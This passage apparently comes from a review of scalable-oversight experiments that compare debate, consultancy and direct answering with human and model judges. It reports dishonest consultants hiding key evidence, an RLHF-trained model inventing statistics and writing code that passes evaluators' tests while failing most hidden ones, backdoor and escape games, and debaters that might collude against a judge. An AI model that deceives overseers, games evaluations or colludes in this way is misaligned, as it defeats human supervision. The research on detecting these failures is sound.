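The nineteen participants were twelve undergraduates on the New York University debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They served as both experts and judges, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story. The rules were the same as in the freighter example. A leaderboard ranked participants by their average score, but scores did not affect pay.

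Between February and August 2023, the group completed 413 sessions, all with human judges. In some sessions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took the place of the human experts.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
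| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error of final decisions | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, judges were right ten percentage points more often under debate than under consultancy (p = 0.04). Perfect accuracy was probably out of reach, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. One question asked for the specialties of two doctors, which were medicine and surgery, but the only options were "blood, brain" and "unknown". Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 92.5%, based on the debaters' ratings of the questions. Judges also differed in skill. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time.

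The debates were also shorter, taking 68% as many rounds as the consultancies. Judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. But debaters used more of their allowance in each round, so judges read only about 11% fewer characters. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants quoted more because the judge had no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

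Only in the human debates was the judges' average score better than the −1 they would have received for writing 50% at the outset. In consultancy, judges averaged −1.24 despite being right 74% of the time, because their confidence did not match their accuracy. A judge who was right that often and always stated 74% confidence would average −0.83, or −0.98 after the deductions for three continuations in a four-round session. A judge who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores about −6.6 on that question, which cancels the gains from several correct decisions.

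Judges were overconfident at the top of the confidence scale under every protocol. Even in human debates, decisions made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates but were overconfident in human consultancies. A supervisor who rechecked only low-confidence decisions would therefore miss a fair number of errors under either protocol, but more under consultancy.

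### What a dishonest consultant can hide

Dishonest human consultants won 40% of the time. A question about the story *The Cool War* shows how a dishonest expert can support a wrong answer with quotes from the text. A Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the judge must decide whether he wants to use them as scapegoats (the correct answer) or wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest expert quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favored any disturbance close to the United States. The honest expert quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car, and the report of their arrest. After three rounds, the judge assigned a 99% probability to the correct answer.

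In the consultancy, a consultant defending the wrong answer repeatedly quoted the arms sale over 11 rounds. When the judge asked what evidence someone defending the other answer would use, the consultant mentioned the arrest but said it would be hard to build a case on, and never mentioned the invoice in the car. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something and asked for the first and last passages of the story, but still ended up assigning the wrong answer a 60% probability.

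A patient judge can sometimes get a consultant to reveal evidence against the consultant's own answer. In *Muck Man*, doctors alter the bodies of people called changelings to suit other planets. A consultant argued that the main benefit of becoming a changeling was superhuman powers, when the correct answer was efficient labor and reduced prison sentences. The consultant quoted the start of a passage about the companies that settled these planets, then a later sentence about high pay attracting few people, and skipped the text between them. The software showed each quotation's position in the text, so the judge could see the gap and asked the consultant to fill it. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge had put 65% on the wrong answer two rounds earlier and ended with 90% on the right one. This took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues describe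 the outcome as atypical.

In feedback sessions, the participants compared tactics for consultancy. Judges found it useful to ask the consultant to extend a quotation, or to quote from parts of the story the consultant had not covered, chosen at random if necessary. They also found it useful to present the opposing account and ask for evidence against it. Dishonest consultants could reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or could win trust by cooperating on everything except the passage that mattered.

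GPT-4 was much worse than human consultants at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer when it lied clumsily or let slip a good argument for the other side, but had no such clue when it was honest and so remained doubtful. This explanation fits what judges reported, but there were only about 38 sessions of each kind, so the 13-point difference could easily be chance. Human consultants showed a 28-point difference in the opposite direction, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

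### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and tagged the causes of the error, often several per session. The percentages are out of 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so one session is about four percentage points.

| Cause of the error | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge never got key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
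| Honest expert failed to present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest expert played on the judge's mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Judge stopped right after switching answers | 4% | 8% |

If the coin assigned honest and dishonest consultants equally often, about 19 of the 25 errors came with a dishonest consultant, and undisclosed evidence played a part in roughly two-thirds of those. Debate addresses this problem only if the honest expert finds the evidence and uses it, which did not happen in 11 of the 24 debates the honest expert lost.

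Stopping too early does more damage in a debate than in a consultancy, because after one round neither expert has had a chance to answer the other. In a debate about the story *The Avenger*, the judge found one opening statement weak, remarked that there was unlikely to be any follow-up, and finished 70% confident in the wrong answer. A third of the debate errors came after the judge stopped too early. Requiring at least one more round after the opening statements, and another after any change of mind, would prevent these early stops, though some of those judges might still have chosen wrongly.

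Experts defending the correct answer sometimes lost because they lied. In one debate, such an expert misrepresented the story, the opponent exposed the lie with quotations, and the judge assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer. Although the rules did not require it, judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This helps judges reach the correct answer only if the experts defending it have learned that they don't need to lie.

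Michael and colleagues predict from these errors that more skilled experts should make debate more reliable, since the honest debater would miss less evidence, and consultancy less reliable, since the dishonest consultant would hide evidence better. The results fit this prediction. Judge accuracy is higher in debate with human experts than with GPT-4 (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). But neither difference is statistically significant, and people and GPT-4 differ in more than their skill at arguing. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that a more skilled dishonest debater would be harder to beat. And a judge who overlooks a clear argument may still overlook it however well the expert puts it.

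### When believing the consultant works better

The experiment makes it possible to put measured values into the accuracy formula. With a dishonest human consultant, judges were right 60% of the time. The overall figure of 74% then implies about 88% with an honest one, if the two kinds of session were equally common. Under the earlier break-even formula, copying the consultant pays once it is right more often than

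$$\frac{0.60}{0.12+0.60} \approx 0.83.$$

With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, the judge would score about 85% and lose five points by not simply agreeing.

The 83% break-even point is a rough estimate. The 60% comes from about 48 sessions, and its sampling error alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 79% to 86%. The estimate also assumes that judges wouldn't trust a consultant more if the consultant had a better record, which is unrealistic.

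Judges' 84% accuracy with debate does not depend on how often a single expert would be right. If that figure carried over, debate would beat both questioning a consultant and copying one whenever the consultant is right less than 84% of the time. Its advantage is largest when the consultant is right only half the time, where copying gives 50% accuracy and questioning gives 74%. The advantage almost disappears when the consultant is right 83% of the time. For a supervisor whose model is usually right, the case for debate in this experiment has to rest on something other than average accuracy, such as catching the model's errors.

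### GPT-4 and the persuaders that followed it

The GPT-4 sessions are now mainly of historical interest. The model used less than half as much of its quotation allowance as the human experts did, and 35% of the text quoted in its debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% in human debates. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question about Pashkov, at least one of them quoted the same remark about disturbances in each of seven rounds. The judge then called the exchange circular and ended it, assigning a 65% probability to the correct answer. Judges rated GPT-4 much lower than the human experts at responding to its opponent's points. They also learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, or about the answer it was supposed to oppose, because its replies often revealed when it was defending the wrong answer.

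Michael and colleagues suggest that the model lied poorly because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest, and perhaps because their own instructions to it needed more work. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the experiment was also too small to reliably detect a ten-point advantage for either protocol. It is therefore weak evidence that debate is useless with language models, and no evidence that people can generally spot a model's lies.

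*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human advisers with a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Most chatted with an adviser, either the model or a person paid to persuade, who was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that the advice might not be helpful.

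| Adviser | Accuracy when steered to the right answer | Accuracy when steered to the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

With a human adviser who was right half the time, people were on average exactly as accurate as they would have been alone. Claude raised accuracy more than human advisers did when it told the truth and lowered it almost twice as much when it lied, so its greater persuasiveness hardly shows in the average. Its influence faded by about one percentage point per question, and quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false answers followed it less afterward. The human advisers' influence didn't fade during the quiz. These chats were short, with no hidden document and no verified quotations, so the figures aren't directly comparable with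 those for the hidden stories. But they do show that people were no longer better liars than models by the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version of which dates from October 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

### How far the result carries

The comparison between human debate and human consultancy was not a clean randomized trial. Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after debates had begun, and added GPT-4 in July. Participants joined and left in the meantime. By the time regular feedback sessions started, the participants were experienced with human debates but still learning to handle consultants, which may have favored debate. An analysis that allowed for differences between judges still found an advantage for debate, but it was barely significant (p = 0.0487). Six of the participants were also running the study, and everyone could see which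 protocol they were in.

More recent evidence also suggests that debate helps human judges more than consultancy does, but it doesn't settle how much more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The gap in final accuracy was about nine points, close to the one Michael and colleagues found.

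Some features of the hidden-story experiment made the judges' task easier than real supervision would be. Judges learned the correct answer after every session, which let them improve their tactics, but a supervisor of a model that knows more than she does may never find out which decisions were wrong. A few quotations could also settle most questions, whereas a debater might have no passage to quote in support of a judgment that comes from seeing thousands of cases, such as a doctor's sense that something is off. The experiment also tested only a gap in information between experts and judges, not a gap in ability.

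The obfuscated arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano were not a significant problem here. This may be because the debaters could point to a text and the judge could ask questions, neither of which the earlier experiments allowed, or because the dishonest debaters never found their best strategies. Michael and colleagues could not tell from the transcripts whether they had, since that would have meant inventing a better lie for each debate and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

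The judges also did not start with opinions about the answers. People who already have opinions may respond to a debate differently. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested this possibility with judges who held opposing views on COVID-19.

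## Experiments with language models told which answer to defend

When Michael and colleagues replaced their human experts with GPT-4 in 2023, debate gave judges no measurable advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little, repeated itself and was bad at lying, so the experiment could not show how debate works when the models argue well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) worked on improving the models' arguments, then tested whether those arguments helped or misled judges.

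These experiments again used a science fiction story hidden from the judge and a question with two possible answers. The experts in the main comparison were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models available when the experiments ran, between November 2023 and January 2024. Every session lasted three rounds. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so the judge read at most 900 words under either protocol. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations.

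Both debaters received nearly identical instructions, which specified the answer to defend but not whether it was correct. Khan and colleagues advise against telling a model that its answer is wrong, because models trained to be honest are then more likely to concede. Concessions make a protocol look better than it is. If the dishonest debater always conceded, the judge would score 100%, but a supervisor can't count on a debater to know the right answer or to give it away. Avoiding concessions is one reason to experiment with long stories, which usually contain some passage that seems to support the wrong answer. A model that has to argue for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, by contrast, often ends up admitting the error.

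Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to make the experts more persuasive without retraining them. In each round of the main comparison, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, compared each candidate with a stock reply claiming that the other side was right, and the software kept the candidate it rated most convincing. The selection never used the correct answer, so it could help both honest and dishonest experts find arguments that would persuade a reader who had not seen the story.

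| Help the judge receives | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Twenty-one people made 953 judgments on the 47 questions of the main test. Unlike the judges in the experiment with human experts, they got no feedback on their decisions after their initial training, which is closer to real supervision. Judges were again ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was statistically significant both for judges who only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and for judges who could question the experts (p = 0.048). The 60% accuracy of people with no expert comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so debate's advantage over answering alone is less certain than its advantage over consultancy. Judges who read finished debates were at least 75% confident on about 65%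 of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

Model judges were barely better than chance with a consultant, mainly because they agreed with almost anything it argued. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest of these consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees 90% of the time and is right 54% of the time must accept 94% of the right answers and 86% of the wrong ones.

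Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions that their human judges got wrong. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debate errors, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained a decisive one. Both problems were less common in the errors with human experts (52% and 46%). Better debaters should therefore help, since most of the debate errors began when the honest side failed to use available evidence.

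Pooling several people's verdicts on a question raised accuracy under both protocols. With six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate reached as much as 98%. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times and the majority decided, its accuracy rose by four points. The same procedure slightly lowered its accuracy in consultancy, as one would expect from verdicts that share a bias toward the consultant.

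### Letting the judge ask questions

Human judges were exactly as accurate when they only read a debate as when they could question the debaters after each round. Model judges were less accurate when a model could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debaters toward whatever she is most unsure about.

Perhaps the judge had already learned most of what she needed from the verified quotations. In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lowest when the experts could argue but not quote, higher when they could do both, and highest when they could only quote. Parrish and colleagues had seen something similar with human writers, whose arguments did not make judges more accurate than the quotations alone. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became clearly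 less accurate as debates went on.

In consultancy, by contrast, model judges became more accurate as the number of rounds increased. Consultants lost some influence over longer sessions, and Khan and colleagues suspect that repeated questions made the judge less inclined to agree. Questions may therefore help the judge more when there is a single expert, with no opponent to raise awkward points. That fits the human consultancies, where a patient judge could sometimes get a dishonest consultant to reveal the missing passage.

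### Persuasiveness and truth

The models in these experiments are long out of date, so the accuracies are now of historical interest. For later models, it matters more whether a judge becomes more or less accurate as the experts become more persuasive.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. They gave each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. When two debaters meet, the ratings predict that

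$$P(\text{judge picks the correct side}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{incorrect}} - E_{\text{correct}})/400}}.$$

If the two ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time. She is right 64% of the time when the correct side has a 100-point advantage, 76% when it has 200 points, and 91% when it has 400. The model judges' 76% accuracy in the main comparison therefore corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side, and the human judges' 88% to about 350.

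Khan and colleagues estimated the ratings by holding a tournament among 20 debaters. They made the debaters from a few models by varying how many candidate arguments each one wrote, or by having another model criticize its drafts. Each debater met four others on 291 questions and argued both sides. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a different set of questions. Three different judge models were each more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

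People were also less accurate when judging weaker debaters. Khan and colleagues tried two, based on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1. People were about as accurate with one as with the other, even though the debaters' ratings differed by about 140 points. Those ratings came from model judges, so models and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things.

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate the more often the consultant won. Some of this would happen even if persuasive skill had nothing to do with the truth. In an invented example, the judge's doubts are treated as an opponent with a fixed rating. The consultant's rating is 100 points above those doubts when it defends a right answer and 100 points below when it defends a wrong one. The judge accepts 64% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so she is right 64% of the time. If the consultant gains 200 points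 whichever answer it defends, she accepts 85% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones, and her accuracy falls to about 60%. After another 200 points, it is 55%. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the gap between the sides stays at 200 points as the model gains points, and the judge is right 76% of the time.

In a debate, general persuasive skill helps both sides and cancels out, so accuracy improves only if the honest side gains more than the dishonest one. A single consultant has no opponent to offset that skill. In the experiment, selection also helped consultants defending the wrong answer more than those defending the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models had already learned to argue well for the truth in ordinary training, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for false answers.

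### When the judge sees the same material

Without an expert, the judge in the hidden-story experiments can't do much better than guess. Khan and colleagues also tried debate on questions that the judge could read in full, and it did not help. On nine of ten benchmarks, debate with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge did worse than letting GPT-4 answer directly. Judging debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4 did not improve Claude 2's accuracy either.

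Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this more thoroughly at Google DeepMind. The experts were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from early 2024. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. There were nine tasks with 128 questions each:

- Three hid a text from the judge: the science fiction stories, Wikipedia articles, and expert explanations of the answers to very hard science questions.
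- Five gave the judge and the experts the same material: exam questions on many subjects, school mathematics, artificial logic puzzles, questions that invite common misconceptions, and the hard science questions without the explanations.
- One had college-level questions with images, which both the judge and the experts could see.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the lead on the image questions was statistically significant. Debate compared much less favorably with direct answering, in which the same judge answers alone, without the hidden text. The table shows this second comparison.

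| Judge | Hidden text | Same material, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so it had no stronger expert to learn from. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judges most like a real supervisor, and only one of them gained. With so many comparisons, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly on the image questions either. Debate had an advantage when a text was hidden from the judge, but every judge did even better when it could read the text.

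An expert who reasons better than the judge may find an error and still be unable to make the judge see it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Eleven of these errors came from the judge's own faulty logic, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In half of the 12 errors they examined on questions about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its answer.

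They also found a weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate when the text was hidden from the judge, but made little difference when the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without noticeably improving the judge's accuracy, and three rounds of debate were no better than one. Khan and colleagues' encouraging trend may therefore depend partly on their choice of stories.

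Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found much the same ranking in their small test on mathematics problems, with debate far above consultancy but only slightly above the judge's own beliefs.

Kenton and colleagues still see some promise in debate. Companies train models mainly to answer questions, so models may be unfamiliar with judging debates, and training them to do it might help. Kenton and colleagues also note that training models to be honest may have made it harder for the debater defending the false answer to argue well. If so, the debate results in these experiments are too favorable.

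### Why a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. The weakness matters most when the judge could have answered well alone. Let $d$ be her accuracy without help, and suppose that on a share $x$ of the questions she simply adopts the consultant's answer. Her accuracy is then

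$$(1-x)\,d + \frac{x}{2}.$$

If a judge would score 80% alone, and half the time she adopts the answer of a consultant who is right 50% of the time, she scores 65%. A debate that leaves her at 75% beats consultancy by ten points but is still five points worse than judging alone. When the story is hidden from her, her accuracy alone, $d$, is close to 50%, so adopting the consultant's answer barely lowers her score, and any gain from debate is also a gain over judging alone.

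An ordinary adviser is usually right more than half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its side, it chose the correct answer on most questions. If the consultant in the example were right 90% of the time, the same half-trusting judge would score 85%, higher than with debate. The formula assumes that she is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers. Real judges usually do a little better than the formula predicts, because false arguments are often less convincing, but their accuracy is still pulled toward 50%.

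Direct answering is therefore the more demanding test whenever the judge sees the same material.

### Hearing both sides without a debate

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge gets evidence for both answers, can compare the two cases directly, and reads each side's replies to the other. To find out how much each difference contributes, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael added two stronger versions of consultancy to their 2024 experiment with trained debaters.

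| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, in two separate sessions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts from the two sessions. This corrects for a judge who trusts everyone too much. Suppose she gives A a 90% probability after hearing the case for A, and gives B an 80% probability after hearing the case for B. Either session alone would have convinced her. Averaging the 90% with the 20% she gave A in the second session gives A 55%, so the stronger case wins. The four-point gain over single consultancy measures the effect of this correction.

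Double consultancy shows the judge both cases at the same time. The experts still work separately, without seeing each other's arguments. The further three points come from the judge being able to compare the cases directly.

The rebuttals could have added at most the remaining two points. Even those may come from a difference in training, because the researchers trained the consultants to persuade a judge who hears nobody else and the debaters to win against an opponent. They found little sign that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions. So most of debate's lead over single consultancy came from the judge hearing both sides, which a supervisor could arrange by asking a model for the best case for each answer.

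This result is disappointing for the theory of debate, because Irving and colleagues expected the judge to benefit from each side exposing the other's lies. But the hidden stories hardly test that mechanism, because if an honest expert can settle the question by quoting the right line, the judge doesn't need anyone to explain what is wrong with the other side's quotation.

### Training models to win

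Selecting the best of 16 arguments only imitates training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained the expert itself. The expert was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, which first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the software played out the debate from each one. The judge's final confidence in that side became the speech's score, and the training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. The reward depended only on winning, and nobody told the model which answers were correct.

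The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to exploit.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against the average of the versions saved during training, up from 31% at the start. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the same period. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, with its win rate rising from 36% to about 50%. But the judge became no more accurate, even when it saw two such consultants' cases side by side.

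After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. Consultants quoted less, although the amount varied so much that the drop was barely significant, and 98% of the text they quoted in later speeches repeated their opening speeches. The researchers also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have partly learned the original judge's weaknesses, while the debaters seem to have learned to present evidence that any judge could use.

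Unusually, the debater in this experiment, Llama 3 8B, was a much weaker model than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and its only advantage was that it could read the story. The experiment shows that rewarding a debater for winning can make it more informative, but it didn't test what happens when training produces a debater that can reason better than its judge.

### Training one model on human approval

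The trained consultants neither improved judges' accuracy nor measurably reduced it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that a model that learns to please human evaluators can do real damage. The models in that study chose their own answers and were not told to deceive anyone, but the training rewarded them for whatever an imperfect evaluator was likely to approve.

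For questions about long passages, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. One learned from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from a reward model based on chatbot users' votes. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

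35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated the models' work. The readers had three minutes per question and could look at the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators did not know whether a model had produced an answer before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
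|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. When the reward was based on verdicts, evaluators' accuracy when the expert was wrong fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall accuracy was below chance. The evaluators had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

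The trained models' arguments for wrong answers had fewer contradictions, and their invented or selective evidence was more believable. In one case a model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests, which the faulty programs could pass. One such program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

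Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The damage therefore came from rewarding answers that evaluators would approve, rather than from training itself.

The result also raises a problem for every experiment that tells a model to defend a falsehood. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It can almost perfectly identify faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through training on human approval. Likewise, a judge who learns to spot assigned lies may be unprepared for a model that has learned to be convincing and may not internally represent its answer as false. Wen and colleagues had no debate condition, so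 it is unknown whether an opponent would have exposed these errors. The models were also small, and the evaluators were short of time.

### When the gap in strength grows

A judge who can supervise a slightly stronger model may fail with a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets less reliable as the gap in ability grows, using models from 2024 and early 2025 such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat the overseer, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When two models' general ratings differ by 400 points, people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten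 times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The predictions are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game against models of equal general strength, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general strength. An overseer facing a model 800 points stronger wins 9% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps has a 50% chance of success, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps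 of 200 points all succeed 33% of the time, and adding more steps lowers the figure again. If overseers start with no advantage, intermediate steps only reduce the chance of success. Engels and colleagues predict that success falls further as the gap grows beyond 400 points.

Debate's 51.7% is less impressive than the comparison with the other figures suggests, because a judge guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. In the debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability. When stronger debaters are no harder to judge, an intermediate overseer adds another chance to fail without making the original judge's task easier, so the best plan is a single step of oversight.

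The flat ratings are still somewhat encouraging. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models were no better at leading a judge to the wrong side of a debate, though they won more often at Backdoor Code, mostly because more of their backdoors worked. The pattern was similar for the hidden stories and the logic puzzles. Khan and colleagues had found that judges became clearly more accurate as debaters improved, and Kenton and colleagues had found that they became slightly more accurate. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but none of these experiments found that more capable debaters made judges less accurate overall, as more persuasive consultants did.

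All of these experiments relied on debaters that were trying to beat each other. Engels and colleagues point out that more advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

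## Experiments with language models that defend their own answer

In most experiments so far, researchers assigned each model an answer to defend. In ordinary use, a model defends the answer it reached itself. It is then wrong less often, but its mistakes are honest, so the judge has no evasive replies to notice.

Kenton and colleagues studied errors of this kind by re-sorting the sessions they had already run with assigned sides. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that played the experts, to answer every question directly. To represent open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had been randomly assigned the model's own answer. To represent open debate, they reused the debates and treated the debater defending the model's own answer as the one that had chosen its side. Because no expert actually chose a side, none could look for the answer most likely to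 persuade the judge, so the results describe honest experts better than strategic ones.

Gemini's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text questions that the judge could read in full, and 71% of the questions with images. Judges believed a single consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. When a text was hidden from them, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

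Judges were also worse at rejecting the model's own mistakes than at rejecting wrong answers assigned by coin flip. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas a model assigned its answer by coin flip must also defend wrong answers to easy questions. If so, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well judges catch a model's own mistakes.

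### How often the expert must be right before debate stops paying

Open debate catches more errors and loses more right answers, so its value depends on how often the expert is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge in open consultancy decides correctly in 90% of the cases where the expert is right and 25% of those where it is wrong, and that open debate changes these figures to 82% and 50%. If $q$ is the share of questions on which the expert is right, her accuracy is the same under both protocols when

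$$0.90\,q + 0.25\,(1-q) = 0.82\,q + 0.50\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 0.25/0.33$, or about 76%. Debate is more accurate below that point and consultancy above it. The table applies the same invented accuracies to experts as good as Gemini was on each type of question.

| Expert is right | Copying the expert | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| 84% | 84.0% | 79.6% | 76.9% |
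| 88% | 88.0% | 82.2% | 78.2% |

With the better experts, the judge is most accurate when it ignores the arguments and copies the expert's answer. Copying beats consultancy once the expert is right about 71% of the time, and beats debate at about 74%. Open consultancy beats debate only above 76%, where copying already beats both, so with these figures it is never the best of the three.

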